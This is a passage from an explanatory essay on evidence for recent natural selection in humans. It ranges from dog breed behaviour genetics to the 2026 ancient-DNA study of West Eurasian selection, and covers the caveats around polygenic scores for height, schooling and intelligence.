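The book's most vivid comparisons are between dog breeds. According to Sotala's summary, Border collies learn a new command after five repetitions, while basset hounds need 80 to 100. Pit bull terriers were responsible for 1,110 attacks in the United States between 1982 and 2006, and Border collies for one. The attack figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many dogs of each breed there were and how their owners treated them.

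Cochran and Harpending also use dogs to answer the common argument that human group averages cannot differ much because about 85% of human genetic variation is within groups and 15% is between them. About 70% of dog genetic variation is within breeds, yet Great Danes are much larger than Chihuahuas because alleles that increase growth are generally more common in Great Danes. Their argument is correct for size and shows that large differences between groups are possible, but each trait must be tested separately.

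Morrill, Hekman and colleagues (2022) made that test for behaviour in *Ancestry-inclusive dog genomics challenges popular breed stereotypes*. They surveyed the owners of 18,385 dogs, about half of them purebred, and sequenced or genotyped the DNA of 2,155. Most behavioural traits had a heritability above 25%, but breed explained about 9% of the variation in behaviour among purebred dogs. It explained about five times as much of the variation in physical traits such as size. Breed was almost useless for predicting how easily a dog is provoked.

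Breed explains nine per cent of the variation in dogs' behaviour, which implies that breed averages typically lie about 0.3 standard deviations from the overall average, since $\sqrt{0.09} = 0.3$. A difference of that size is little help in predicting one dog's behaviour, but it is noticeable across many dogs. Morrill and colleagues found that a golden retriever had a 40% chance of being in the most sociable quarter of dogs, compared with 22% for a mixed-breed dog.

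Owners' answers may partly reflect what they expect of a breed, so the researchers also looked at dogs of very mixed ancestry. When more than 26,000 volunteers guessed the ancestry of 30 such dogs from their appearance, they identified only about a fifth of it, so stereotypes should have little influence on owners' answers about these dogs. Border collie ancestry still made a mixed-breed dog slightly more responsive to commands. Labrador ancestry had no significant effect on sociability with people, although owners of purebred Labradors rated them as unusually sociable.

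Other studies have given larger numbers. *Genome-Wide Association Studies Reveal Neurological Genes for Dog Herding, Predation, Temperament* cites an average heritability of 0.51 among breeds for 14 behavioural traits. But that figure describes differences among breeds, which can be highly heritable even if most dogs of every breed overlap. The causes of such differences are also easier to misread. Studies have repeatedly linked the small-size allele of one growth gene to fear and aggression, but *GWAS for behavioral traits in golden retrievers identifies genes* notes that a link with size may be confounded, for instance if owners treat small dogs differently. Comparisons within a single breed largely avoid this problem.

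The timing of selection in dogs also matters for Cochran and Harpending's argument. Modern breeds are less than 160 years old, or about 50 to 80 generations, and the people who founded them selected mainly for looks. Morrill and colleagues think that the behaviours people associate with breeds come from earlier selection on many alleles over thousands of years, while dogs hunted, guarded and herded. The study *You talkin’ to me?* similarly suggests that selection for working roles influenced how sensitive dogs are to human speech. Dogs show that selection can reshape behaviour within a species, but most of the evidence concerns slow changes, and dog generations are short. If a generation lasts two or three years, dogs have had roughly as many generations in the 15,000 years since domestication as humans have had in the last 140,000 to 210,000 years.

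### How breeding differs from natural selection

Selection by a breeder can be stronger than almost any found in nature. If only the tamest fifth of each generation breeds, the parents are 1.4 standard deviations tamer than their generation's average. That is about fifty times as strong as the selection in the example of a state that kills the most aggressive 1%. With a heritability of 40%, average tameness would shift by more than one standard deviation in two generations, whereas a shift of that size would take 100 generations in the state example.

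Breeders can also ignore everything except the trait they want. They feed and protect animals that would die in the wild, so trusting strangers does a fox no harm. Natural selection acts on all the consequences of a trait. Boldness may help a herder defend his animals but also get him killed in a feud, and a drought can change whether it helps or harms him overall. Breeders keep their animals apart, whereas people marry into neighbouring groups and bring their alleles with them. The fox and dog results are therefore good evidence that mammals have enough genetic variation in behaviour for selection to work on, but we can learn very little from them about how strongly or steadily selection acted on people.

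According to the *self-domestication hypothesis*, humans went through a process like the domestication of dogs and foxes, but without a breeder. On this view, people killed, expelled or refused to mate with violent, hot-tempered individuals, and so selected for lower reactive aggression, the impulsive kind that follows a provocation. Supporters point to the smaller brow ridges and shorter faces of modern humans as signs of a domestication syndrome. But most of those changes are too old to be linked to farming. The anthropologist Richard Wrangham, probably the hypothesis's best-known advocate, places the start of the process around 300,000 years ago. If he is right, it happened mostly before people spread across the world, and would have made all human populations calmer.

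Sotala's summary of the book reports that skeletons have become lighter in the last 10,000 years, and that European skull volume has fallen by 10% from its peak about 20,000 years ago. These changes might fit self-domestication, but they might also reflect smaller bodies, softer food or less need for strength. The criticism of the fox experiment makes it harder to choose self-domestication as the explanation. Lord and colleagues compared ten publications on the domestication syndrome and found no trait that appeared on all ten lists, so a lighter skeleton is weak evidence of a calmer temperament.

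### Three changes to the body

The evidence is much better for some changes in human bodies, probably most clearly for the allele that lets adults digest milk. Hawks dates it to between 6,000 and 10,000 years ago, and reports that a 2007 study found no copies in Neolithic skeletons from a part of Europe where its frequency now exceeds 90%. According to Sotala, about 25% of central Europeans carried it 3,000 years ago, and about 80% of central and northern Europeans do today. On the simple model, a rise that fast requires an advantage of roughly 2%, if migration didn't contribute much. Cochran and Harpending infer an advantage of at least 2 or 3% for such traits.

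Malaria has led to a wider range of genetic adaptations. Geneticists knew of more than two dozen by 2007, according to *Genome study places modern humans in the evolutionary fast lane* (Mattmiller, 2007). One of them, the Duffy-null blood type, removes a protein that one malaria parasite uses to enter red blood cells. Another is the sickle-cell allele. One copy protects against severe malaria, but two copies cause a serious disease. Selection therefore keeps the allele at an intermediate frequency where malaria is common and acts against it elsewhere.

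Most people who move to high altitude, where the air is thin, produce more red blood cells. The extra cells carry more oxygen but can thicken the blood dangerously. A version of the gene *EPAS1* that restrains this response is very common in Tibetans and rare in the closely related Han Chinese. It came from Denisovans, an extinct group of humans, and selection may have begun to favour it in Tibet only about 9,000 years ago. Cochran and Harpending argued in 2009 that modern humans could have acquired useful alleles ready-made by interbreeding with Neanderthals. Tibetans' ancestors did acquire this one through interbreeding, though with Denisovans.

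These cases are convincing because several kinds of evidence agree. Researchers know what each allele does in the body, and the allele is common where a pressure would favour it. DNA from living people or ancient skeletons indicates that it spread faster than drift would allow. Milk digestion comes close to a repeated experiment, since different mutations with the same effect spread in several dairying populations, and no such selection occurred where dairy animals were unimportant.

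No allele for a temperament is this well supported. The closest case is an allele common in East Asia that affects alcohol metabolism. It speeds up the conversion of alcohol into a toxic product that can cause flushing and nausea, and its carriers drink less on average. It shows strong signs of selection, although nobody is sure what the advantage was. Recent selection seems to have affected behaviour here, but mainly through the liver, and a person who feels ill after one glass may value company and pleasure as much as anyone else.

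### Has human evolution sped up?

In *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution* (2007), Hawks, Wang and colleagues searched the whole genome for recent selection instead of studying one allele at a time. Cochran and Harpending were co-authors, so the study is not independent of their book. The data came from the HapMap project, which had recorded 3.9 million DNA variants in people of European, West African and East Asian ancestry.

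Their method relies on the DNA around a favoured allele. When a new allele spreads quickly, recombination has little time to separate it from the neighbouring DNA, so many people inherit it inside the same long block. University of Utah lecture slides show one such block on chromosome 2, apparently around the lactase gene. It covers nearly a million DNA letters in Europeans and is absent in the African and Asian samples. Recombination shortens a block at a roughly known rate, so the block's length can also be used to estimate the allele's age.

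The researchers looked for alleles at frequencies between about 22% and 78%. They found more than 3,000 apparent cases of selection in the West African sample, more than 2,800 in the European one and more than 2,300 in the East Asian one. Many of the alleles were around 10,000 years old, and far fewer were 40,000 or 80,000 years old.

A high recent rate of selection doesn't by itself show that selection accelerated, because the rate might always have been high. The researchers therefore worked out what a constant rate of about half an adaptive change per year would imply. Humans and chimpanzees have evolved separately for about six million years each, or 12 million years in total, so about six million such changes should separate them. But only about 40,000 of their genetic differences alter the building blocks of proteins, and selection probably favoured a minority of those. A constant rate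 would also have left people with at least ten times less genetic diversity than they have, because each completed sweep removes variation from the DNA around it. The researchers concluded that the recent rate was around 100 times the long-term one, and attributed the increase to population growth and changes in how people lived.

This is a strong argument against a constant high rate, but weaker support for the hundredfold figure, which depends on how many of the recent cases are real. If some of them were caused by migration or population growth instead of selection, the recent rate would be lower and the acceleration smaller. The method is also better at finding recent selection, because old blocks have had longer to break up.

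Another team had found similar signals. *A Map of Recent Positive Selection in the Human Genome* (Voight, Kudaravalli and colleagues, 2006) used a related method on the same project's data and, by Hawks's count, identified more than 600 regions. But Jonathan Pritchard, whose group produced that map, later argued in Scientific American's *How We Are Evolving* (2010) that classic sweeps by single mutations had been relatively rare in the past 60,000 years. He thought they usually needed steady pressures over tens of thousands of years, which humans seldom experienced once they began to migrate and invent new technologies. His argument is compatible with many unfinished sweeps, and the 2007 study itself depends on completed ones being scarce. But his argument casts doubt on the assumption that an allele that was becoming more common would have continued to do so.

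In 2007 Hawks also told Mattmiller that people today differ more genetically from people of 5,000 years ago than those people differed from Neanderthals. Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because the Neanderthal line had been separate from ours for hundreds of thousands of years and had accumulated far more differences. At most, it could be true of recently selected variants.

The test found direct signs of selection on about 1,800 genes, or 7% of all human genes. Because it missed alleles that were too rare or too common, the researchers estimated that selection might have affected about one gene in seven over the last 40,000 years. In *How human evolution has been speeding up* (April 2026), Hawks wrote that he could not be sure the one-in-seven estimate was even within a factor of ten of the truth. He noted that in 2007 the team could say little about how population history had affected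 the blocks of linked DNA, which may have made the estimate too high. They also had no way to detect selection on alleles that were already common when selection began, which made the estimate too low.

He now thinks it was about right, because a large study of ancient DNA published that month found a similar proportion for western Eurasia. However, the geneticist Sasha Gusev told Carl Zimmer (2026) that accepting the study's findings still takes "a leap of faith". The estimate of one gene in seven covers all kinds of genes, and the selected genes whose function is best understood mostly affect disease, diet and pigmentation.

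## What does ancient DNA show about selection since farming began?

For most of the past two decades, geneticists thought selection had rarely spread a new allele to everyone in a human population. David Reich, a Harvard geneticist who studies ancient DNA, described the main evidence to Dwarkesh in *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*. The ancestors of Europeans and East Asians separated 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, or 1,500 to 2,000 generations. In 1,500 generations, a mutation that raises fitness by 1% per copy could spread from a single copy among 10,000 people to more than 99% of all copies of the gene. If this had often happened in one population and not the other, then at many places in the genome nearly all Europeans would have one allele and nearly all East Asians another. Such *fixed differences* are extremely rare.

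Graham Coop and colleagues, in *The Role of Geography in Human Adaptation* (2009), found only a handful of them, hardly more than drift would produce. Ryan Hernandez and colleagues concluded in 2011 that *Classic Selective Sweeps Were Rare in Recent Human Evolution*. Ancient DNA did little to change this view at first. A 2015 search of the whole genome found 12 places where selection had acted in Europe and the Near East, and by 2024 the most any search had found was 21. In September 2024, Gusev was still trying to explain, in *Where are the recent selective sweeps?*, why there were "surprisingly few".

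In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (2026), Akbari, Perry and colleagues reported hundreds of cases of directional selection. Hawks took this study, led by Reich, as support for his old estimate of one gene in seven. The team analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in West Eurasia (Europe and its neighbours in the Near East) over the last 18,000 years, including new data from 10,016 of them. They added 6,438 living people and examined 9.7 million variants.

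Sample size matters because each skeleton supplies only two copies of any stretch of DNA. With 100 skeletons from a period, an allele's estimated frequency of 10% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. With 2,000, the margin is about one point, small enough to detect the slow changes that weak selection produces.

### Separating selection from migration

A larger sample alone doesn't distinguish selection from migration. About 4,500 years ago, herders from the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas spread across Europe, and Reich estimates that their DNA replaced 40 to 80% of the DNA there. This changed the frequency of almost every allele, whether or not it was useful.

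Earlier studies tried to reconstruct the mixture of ancestral populations and then looked for alleles that didn't fit. Akbari and colleagues instead measured how similar each person's genome was to every other person's, and tested whether knowing when people lived improved the prediction of which alleles they carried. For each allele $j$ and person $i$, their model is

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha_j + s_j t_i + g_{ij}$$

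Here $p_{ij}$ is the allele's frequency in the population where the person lived, $t_i$ is the date, and $\alpha_j$ sets the allele's present-day level. The term $g_{ij}$ adjusts for ancestry, since people with similar genomes get similar values. If an allele became common in Hungary only because steppe herders arrived, $g_{ij}$ should account for the change, because the newcomers' ancestry is visible throughout their genomes. The steady trend that remains, $s_j$, represents selection.

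Reich said the method treats West Eurasia as an archipelago of small populations, each fairly isolated for a few centuries between migrations. An allele might rise from 30% to 32% in Hungary, from 25% to 27% in Britain, and from 15% to 17% in Italy, each during a different quiet period. No single change would be convincing evidence of selection, but if nearly all such changes go in the same direction, drift becomes an unlikely explanation.

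The model assumes, unrealistically, that selection on an allele was equally strong at all times and places. Hawks points out that the method probably missed alleles for which selection changed substantially. The frequency of one allele that increases the risk of tuberculosis rose from almost zero to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3%. The team found strong evidence of selection in each period when it analysed them separately, but a single trend fitted to the whole period can miss such a reversal.

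### How strong does the evidence have to be?

With 9.7 million variants to test, some will show large trends by chance. Geneticists usually accept a result only if chance would produce it less than once in 20 million tests, which normally means an estimate at least 5.45 standard errors from zero. But in the raw results, the median squared test statistic across the whole genome was 4.75 times what chance alone would give, so either selection or some error in the method was affecting a great many variants.

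The usual remedy is to scale every result down by the median inflation, which would have raised the threshold to about 11.9 standard errors. Akbari and colleagues thought this was too strict because it assumes that selection has not affected the typical variant. They believe that most of the genome lies close enough to a selected allele to have changed along with it.

Akbari and colleagues instead used GWAS results from living people to set the threshold. An allele that affects the body is more likely to matter for survival than a random piece of DNA, so variants truly under selection should appear in GWAS results more often than random variants do. As the threshold rises and false cases drop out, this overlap should increase, then level off once nearly all the remaining cases are real. It levelled off at 5.2 times the rate for random variants when the threshold reached 8.23 standard errors.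 They adopted that threshold and estimate that any variant above it has a more than 99% chance of reflecting selection.

The number of discoveries depends heavily on this step. The method works only if false signals are no more likely than random variants to fall on DNA that affects traits. *Background selection* might break that assumption, because when selection removes harmful mutations, it also removes nearby variation, mostly in functional parts of the genome. After the team adjusted for this, the overlap levelled off at the same threshold, but at 2.4 times the random rate instead of 5.2.

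The team also simulated European history with and without directional selection, and the overlap with GWAS results appeared only in the simulations with selection. The DNA surrounding the selected variants also showed the pattern that a spreading allele leaves behind. The threshold therefore seems reasonable for measuring selection, although simulations can rule out only the sources of error that researchers simulate.

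### Hundreds of selected alleles

Akbari and colleagues found 479 separate places in the genome that passed the threshold. Sixty-nine are in the HLA region, a dense cluster of immune genes on chromosome 6. When the team lowered the threshold to include variants with an even chance of being real, it found 7,689 places outside that region. About half of these, or at least 3,800, should be genuine, but nobody can tell which ones.

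The median selection coefficient outside the HLA region was 0.86%, and the range was 0.43% to 4.3%. These figures compare people with two copies of an allele to people with none, so the median is about 0.43% per copy. At that rate, an allele at 10% frequency would reach about 33% in ten thousand years. The median includes only alleles under selection strong enough to detect.

The clearest cases mostly involve disease, diet and skin colour. An HLA allele that is now the main genetic risk factor for coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten, rose from almost nothing to about 20% in the last 4,000 years. People in the region had begun to eat wheat long before then, so the allele probably protected its carriers against an infection. The allele for blood type B rose from almost nothing to about 10% in 6,000 years. The team found nine alleles for lighter skin that passed the threshold, a tenth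 that probably reflects selection, and none for darker skin.

Some of the results contradict earlier claims. Geneticists had suggested that selection favoured an allele associated with straight hair and male baldness, but its frequency fell from about 50% to 20% in 7,000 years. The main cystic fibrosis allele showed no trend. Of 38 places in the genome outside the HLA region that earlier searches had identified as under selection, only 18 passed the new test, mostly because the earlier methods had not fully removed the effects of mixture between populations.

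The allele that makes alcohol unpleasant for many East Asians has also been spreading in West Eurasia, with a selection coefficient of 2.3%, although it is still uncommon there. This doesn't show that selection acted on drinking. The Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* gives red hair as a similar case. Red hair may have been useful 4,000 years ago, it may have spread because the same allele had some more important effect, or selection may have acted on a neighbouring gene.

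Akbari and colleagues attribute only 2.16% of the changes in allele frequencies to directional selection. Migration, drift and selection that changed direction account for the rest. A share this small can still involve thousands of alleles, because the frequency of nearly every allele in the region changed a great deal. The small share also helps explain why earlier searches found so little directional selection.

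### Why so few differences became fixed

If selection on hundreds of alleles had been this strong for 50,000 years, Europeans and East Asians should have many more fixed differences than they do. An allele with the median advantage throughout that time would have risen from 10% when their ancestors separated to about 99% today. Akbari and colleagues offer two explanations, and both may be right.

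One is that selection on the same allele changed over time. The team compared the age of each favoured allele with the time it would have needed to reach its present frequency at its estimated rate of selection. About a third of the favoured alleles are the original human versions, which existed long before the period studied. Another third arose as mutations, but roughly ten times longer ago than their present frequency would require. Selection cannot have favoured these alleles at the same rate ever since they appeared, or they would have become universal long ago. Only the remaining third, at most, could be classic sweeps that began when the mutation arose and have not yet finished.

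The tuberculosis allele is an obvious example of a change in selection, as is the main allele for haemochromatosis, a disease in which iron builds up in the body. The haemochromatosis allele rose from about 1% to 5% between 5,000 and 2,000 years ago and has since fallen to about 4%. An allele that was useful for a few thousand years and harmful for the next few thousand would never become a fixed difference, however strong the selection was. This fits Pritchard's earlier argument that human environments rarely stayed the same long enough to complete a sweep.

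The other explanation is that selection became stronger. Selection on immune, heart and metabolic traits was stronger in the Bronze Age, which began in the region about 5,000 years ago, than in the earlier hunter-gatherer and early farming periods. Reich found the timing surprising, because farming had reached Europe about 3,500 years before the Bronze Age. He suggested that the denser settlements of the Bronze Age changed human biology more than the first crops had, because people lived closer to their animals and caught more diseases from them and from each other.

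There is good evidence for this increase within the last 10,000 years, at least for those two groups of traits. The claim that selection was weaker still in the previous 40,000 years is mostly inferred from the scarcity of fixed differences, and the ancient DNA covers little of that time. Selection could have been strong throughout if it changed direction more often than anyone had thought. Mixture between populations might also have undone some sweeps, since newcomers who lacked an allele would have made it less common again.

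### Changes in the scores

The results for polygenic scores are more relevant to the evolution of minds. Akbari and colleagues used 563 GWAS of people of European ancestry to test whether alleles with similar effects on a trait tended to change in frequency in the same direction. They left out the HLA region, where a few alleles could dominate the result.

The team ran three tests on each of the 563 GWAS. The first measured how far the average polygenic score changed, after allowing for ancestry with the same kind of model as before. The second repeated this with a score that counts only whether each allele raises or lowers the trait, because the exact size of an effect is less likely to hold in ancient people. The third measured the correlation across the genome between an allele's effect on the trait and its selection coefficient. Forty-four of the GWAS gave significant results in all three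 tests after the team corrected for the number of tests.

Akbari and colleagues estimate the following changes in some of these scores. Changes are in standard deviations of the score among living people, and the figure after each ± is the standard error.

| What the score predicts today | Change per 10,000 years |
|---|---|
| Household income | +1.12 ± 0.12 |
| Walking pace | +0.87 ± 0.13 |
| Intelligence test results | +0.74 ± 0.12 |
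| Years of schooling | +0.63 ± 0.13 |
| Bipolar disorder | −0.63 ± 0.13 |
| Smoking | −0.68 ± 0.13 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 ± 0.12 |
| Body fat percentage | −1.04 ± 0.13 |
| Darker skin | −1.80 ± 0.10 |

A change of +0.74 means that, without any migration, the average person of 10,000 years ago would have had a lower score than about 77% of people today. The score predicts only part of the differences in intelligence test results even among living people, so this does not mean that the average person then would have done worse on such a test than 77% of people today.

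The nine results in the table are also not independent, because many of the alleles that lower body fat and the risk of diabetes today are also associated with more schooling, higher income and better test results. A single episode of selection could therefore have moved several scores at once, and the data cannot show which trait, if any, selection acted on. None of the twelve traits that Akbari and colleagues discuss at length is a temperament or a moral attitude. The closest are probably smoking and schooling, which depend on many things besides a person's values.

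The scores for schooling, income and test results rose mostly before 2,000 years ago and have shown almost no trend since. Reich told Dwarkesh that selection on the test score was strongest between 4,000 and 2,000 years ago, at about two standard deviations per ten thousand years. That would have raised the score by about 0.4 standard deviations over those two millennia, roughly half the total increase. Reich had expected any such selection to be strongest in recent centuries, when people had more use for these abilities.

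In Iceland, the score for schooling has recently fallen. According to Reich, a 2017 study found a drop of about 0.1 standard deviations in a century. This is about 16 times as fast as the long-term rise, and at that rate the gain of the last 10,000 years would be gone in little more than 600 years. So even a trend that lasted thousands of years is a poor guide to the direction of selection now.

### Weak signals from the brain

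Another analysis in the same study seems at first to contradict the results for psychological scores. Akbari and colleagues took the variants with the strongest evidence of selection and, for different kinds of traits, compared their contribution to heritability with the contribution expected from their number. A ratio of 1 means the two are equal.

The ratio was 5.7 for blood and immune traits, 2.1 for heart and metabolic traits, and 0.99 for psychiatric and neurological traits (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.08). For behavioural traits it was 1.23 (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.46), so there may be a slight excess, but the study could not establish one. Judging by these figures alone, selection since farming began seems to have been mainly about disease.

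The team's explanation is that selection on the brain was spread across too many genetic variants for this analysis to detect it. A few dozen alleles can make a large difference to an immune trait, whereas psychiatric traits are shaped by a great many variants, most with tiny effects. The team did find a moderate excess for psychiatric traits when it included variants with weaker evidence of selection, which supports this explanation.

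They also tested how many places in the genome they had to leave out before the change in a score stopped being significant. The number was 79 for skin colour, 584 for bipolar disorder, 825 for schizophrenia, and between 449 and 1,056 for schooling, income and test results. The larger numbers are consistent with real selection spread across very many places in the genome. They are also consistent with a small bias that affects thousands of alleles in the same way, so the case for selection is only as strong as the evidence that the scores are free of such a bias.

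Brain volume showed no trend in any of the three tests, even though people with alleles for a larger brain tend to get slightly more schooling. The genetic correlation between the two traits is a modest 0.26, so selection could have changed one without the other. Akbari and colleagues also divided the schooling score into a part related to cognitive ability and a part related to everything else that keeps people in education. Both parts rose, with no significant difference between them. This counts against the idea that selection favoured only intelligence.

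### Could ancestry explain the scores?

Height shows how large a bias from population structure can be. Without any correction for ancestry, the score for height appeared to have changed over time, with very strong statistical support (p = 7 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹). After the correction, there was no good evidence of any change (p = 0.21), because the whole signal had come from migrations.

The genetic score for intelligence tests would be just as misleading without a correction. Reich said that the average score of European hunter-gatherers was three standard deviations below today's average, while the first farmers' average was about the same as today's. The average therefore jumped when farmers moved in, and the method counts this jump as migration rather than selection. The jump may not reflect a difference in ability at all, because a GWAS often identifies a variant that lies near the one with the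 effect. Hawks warns that the two variants may not occur together in an ancient population, which would make the score a poor measure of how that population differed from living people.

The correction might be incomplete, so the team repeated the tests for 31 traits using GWAS results from East Asia. Ancestry differences within China or Japan are unrelated to those in ancient Europe, so if ancestry differences among Europeans had caused the trends, the trends should disappear when the weights come from East Asians. But the East Asian and European results agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.43, 0.75 and 0.81 in the three tests. With East Asian weights, schooling was the only trait that passed all three tests after correction for the number of traits.

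Reich said that he and his colleagues had found the schooling result hard to believe until they saw this. It is probably the best evidence that the trend is real, since it is hard to think of a bias that would link schooling in modern China to the dates of European skeletons. But it doesn't explain why those alleles were useful in the Bronze Age, when few people went to school.

The team also used GWAS that compare the alleles parents pass to their children with the ones they don't. A child receives one of each parent's two alleles at random, so ancestry cannot bias the comparison. The results for 34 traits agreed moderately with those from ordinary GWAS. The schooling score still rose when it was weighted using these results, with p-values of 0.027, 0.016 and 0.029 in the three tests.

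The family result is much weaker than it may appear. With 34 traits, about one would reach a p-value of 0.03 by chance in any given test. Passing all three tests adds little, because their results are highly correlated. The median sample was only about 13,000 people, so a real effect could easily look this weak. The family studies are compatible with selection on alleles that affect a person's own schooling, but would not be convincing without the East Asian result.

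### Other objections

Even if ancestry doesn't explain the trends, *stabilising selection* might. It favours people near a trait's average and removes variation on both sides, so allele frequencies change while the average stays the same. Akbari and colleagues reply that this process is far too slow to account for the changes in their data, which cover only a few hundred generations. They estimate that it would take 10,000 to 100,000 generations for an allele with a typical effect. By contrast, when the best value of a trait shifts, selection can move the average towards it in about 100 generations.

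Vince Buffalo and Graham Coop's work on linked selection had raised another possibility. Selection against a new harmful mutation also makes nearby neutral alleles rarer for a while, which can look like a trend. Akbari and colleagues answer that such a trend lasts only 10 to 20 generations, about the margin of error in the skeletons' dates, and that it would have to occur in the same direction in many separate populations. Their simulations of this process did not reproduce the patterns in the real data.

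These replies seem strong for the individual alleles that passed the threshold, but somewhat less so for the psychological scores, where a very small error repeated across a thousand alleles would be enough to create a false signal. The published version thanks Gusev and Coop for their online comments, but Gusev later said that accepting the findings takes a leap of faith, which suggests that the revisions did not fully persuade him.

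The method's design could also have caused it to miss some selection. When one population replaces another, the model attributes the whole change in allele frequencies to ancestry. If the newcomers had more children partly because of their alleles, that was natural selection too. When Dwarkesh raised this with Reich, he agreed that it probably should count in some respects. Hawks likewise argues that populations often grew because they carried useful alleles. But migration changes allele frequencies across the whole genome at once, and a group can also expand because of its weapons, crops or luck, so the same data provide no good way to tell which alleles, if any, helped.

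## Does a change in genetic scores mean that minds changed?

Akbari and colleagues estimated that the genetic score for intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations over ten thousand years. A genetic score is a prediction from DNA, and usually a weak one, so a large change in the score can correspond to a small change in the trait. If a score explains a share $R^2$ of the variation in a trait, two people whose scores differ by one standard deviation differ in the trait by $R$ standard deviations on average.

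Height is a good check on this rule. In *Identification and analysis of individuals who deviate from their genetically-predicted phenotype*, a score based on 3,198 genetic variants explained 31.6% of the variation in height among 158,951 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. People one standard deviation higher on the score were on average 0.562 standard deviations taller, and 0.562 is the square root of 0.316.

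Scores for intelligence tests are much less accurate. If such a score explains 5% of the variation in results, the predicted change is

$$0.74 \times \sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.17$$

standard deviations, or about 2.5 IQ points. In many industrialised countries average IQ rose by roughly that much in a single decade of the twentieth century, which is far too fast for a genetic change.

### Why the real change could be larger or smaller

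The figure of 0.17 depends on the assumptions that the score's weights were right for ancient people and that nothing outside the score changed. The real change could have been smaller, or even a decrease, if some weights reflect ancestry or upbringing instead of the alleles' effects. Alleles the score leaves out may also have shifted the trait in the opposite direction. Diet, disease and childhood conditions can alter a trait far more than a genetic change of this size.

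The real change could also have been much larger. Suppose that test results have a heritability of 50%, so that a score explaining 5% of the variation captures only a tenth of the genetic part. If selection favoured exactly the abilities that the tests measure, it would have raised the frequency of the helpful alleles that the score misses as well. The predicted change would then be

$$0.74 \times \frac{0.50}{\sqrt{0.05}} \approx 1.65$$

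standard deviations, ten times as much. This is hard to believe, because it requires selection to have acted for thousands of years on precisely what a modern test measures. But nothing in the score itself rules it out, so 0.17 is neither a minimum nor a maximum.

### How the evidence for selection on height collapsed

Height should be the easiest polygenic trait to study because it is highly heritable and easy to measure, and its GWAS are very large. For several years it was also the best example of recent selection on a polygenic trait in humans.

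From 2012 on, several teams reported that height-increasing alleles were more common in northern Europe than in southern Europe, by more than genetic drift could explain. Others found similar differences among ancient populations. Another method, which uses nearby rare mutations to date recent changes in allele frequency, suggested that these alleles had become more common in Britain within the last 2,000 years. Most of these studies took their weights from GIANT, a consortium that had combined 79 GWAS covering 253,288 people.

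The researchers knew that population structure could produce a false result, so they looked for confirmation in families. Because full siblings have the same ancestors, comparing them should avoid this problem. An analysis of about 17,500 sibling pairs found the same south-to-north trend, which made the case seem very strong.

Two teams then repeated the tests with weights from UK Biobank, whose participants have much more uniform ancestry than GIANT's. Both teams included people who had published the earlier claims. *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* (Berg, Harpak and colleagues, 2019) found no north–south trend in any of the four versions of the data it tested. *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification* (Sohail, Maier and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the average scores of 19 European populations differed by more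 than drift predicts. The p-value was about $10^{-220}$ with GIANT's weights and $5 \times 10^{-7}$ with UK Biobank's. With weights from UK Biobank siblings, the difference was no longer significant.

The two sets of weights were almost the same, with a genetic correlation of 0.94. The problem came from tiny errors in the same direction. If northern Europeans are taller partly because of their environment, a GWAS that doesn't fully correct for ancestry will attribute some of that height to any allele that is more common in the north. Suppose it overestimates the effect of 1,000 such alleles by a tenth of a millimetre per copy, an error too small to detect in any one allele, and each is five percentage points more common in the north. Northerners will carry about 100 more copies on average, so the score will overestimate their height by a centimetre.

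The family check failed because of a programming bug. Berg and colleagues noticed that in the sibling data, the older allele appeared to make people taller at 1,201 of 1,642 places in the genome, when one would expect about half. In November 2018 the scientists who had released the data confirmed that the bug had left population structure in the weights. After they fixed it, the count was 851 of 1,699, and the evidence for selection disappeared.

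Selection on height may still have happened. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* (Howe, Nivard and colleagues, 2022) used about four times as many siblings as the earlier UK Biobank analysis and again found that height-increasing alleles had become more common in Britain over the last 2,000 years. But the correlation between an allele's association with height and its recent rise was only 0.012, compared with 0.078 in Sohail and colleagues' analysis of GIANT. The British result doesn't conflict with the lack of a trend in ancient DNA, which covered a longer period and a much larger region.

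### What geneticists do differently now

Berg and colleagues advised researchers testing for selection on polygenic traits to use samples with little population structure. They also wanted researchers to have the full genetic data, including data from families, to check whether a result held up under a different analysis. Akbari and colleagues followed much of this advice by repeating their tests with family-based weights and with weights from East Asia.

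Researchers have also become more wary of alleles with only weak evidence of an association. Sohail and colleagues found that different GWAS gave fairly consistent results for the alleles most strongly associated with height, and that the worst bias came from the many alleles that missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Yet a score often predicts best in living people when it includes these alleles. For example, the score for schooling used in *Associations of genetic variants for educational success with risk and time preferences* includes every variant tested, however weak its association. A score designed for prediction may therefore be a poor choice for studying the past.

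The usual correction for population structure, which is based on common variants, can miss structure that arose recently within a small area. Zaidi and Mathieson found this in simulations described in *Quantitative Human Paleogenetics* (2021), a review of what ancient DNA can reveal about complex traits. The review also describes a comparison of many GWAS by Refoyo-Martínez and colleagues, who found that the evidence for selection depended heavily on the ancestry of the people whose data were used to estimate the weights.

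### What siblings reveal about schooling and test results

Family environment and mate choice, as well as ancestry, can distort genetic scores for schooling. Parents who stayed in school longer may have alleles that helped them do so, and they pass some of these to their children. They may also read to their children more and live near better schools. In a standard GWAS, both routes contribute to the association between the child's alleles and the child's schooling. If well-educated people tend to marry tall people, their children will inherit alleles for both, and alleles for height will look as if they affect schooling.

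Comparing siblings can remove most of this. If one brother inherits an allele from his mother and the other doesn't, the difference is due to chance, and both grew up with the same parents. Howe and colleagues compared 178,076 siblings from 77,832 families on 25 traits and calculated how much each association shrank relative to an ordinary GWAS of the same people.

| Trait | Shrinkage within families | 95% confidence interval |
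|---|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms | 50% | 18 to 82% |
| Years of schooling | 47% | 41 to 52% |
| Cognitive ability | 22% | 6 to 37% |
| Ever having smoked | 19% | 9 to 30% |
| Height | 10% | 8 to 12% |

Estimates for body mass index, blood pressure and most other physical traits shrank little or not at all. But the estimated share of variation that common variants explain fell from 13% to 4% for schooling and from 24% to 14% for cognitive ability.

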